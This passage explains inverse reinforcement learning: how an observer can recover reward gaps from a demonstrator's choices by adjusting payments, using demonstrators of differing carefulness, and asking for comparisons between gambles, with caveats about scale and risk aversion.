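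The observer can find a suitable payment quickly. If it knows only that the gap is between 0 and 1,000, it can offer 500, see which action the demonstrator takes, and keep halving the range. Ten choices reduce the range to about 1, because the demonstrator rarely errs unless the payment is already close to the gap. The demonstrator takes both actions equally often when the payment equals the gap, so the observer can find the gap without knowing β. However, the observer must know how much the payment is worth to the demonstrator.

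A different demonstrator may also help. Barnett and colleagues found that a less careful person can be more informative than a careful one, provided the observer knows how careful each is. If the demonstrator is a computer program, the observer may be able to read its action probabilities directly instead of estimating them from a record. A probability of two in a billion is then as useful as one of 0.119, as long as the program computes its probabilities from accurate Q-values. A trained neural network may be inaccurate for actions it rarely took during training.

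Skalse and Abate also suggest combining IRL with other sources of data. For example, the observer could ask the demonstrator to compare gambles, which can reveal relative gaps even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake. Suppose a person can choose between room B's reward of 1.9 for certain and a gamble that gives 2 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Someone who cares only about the expected reward switches to the gamble when q exceeds 0.95. If the observer knows that the corridors give no reward themselves, this switching point implies that the gap at the start is one twentieth of the gap in room A. The comparisons do not reveal the overall scale, and they mislead if the person dislikes risk. Someone who switches only when q reaches 0.98 would lead the observer to estimate room B's reward as 1.96.
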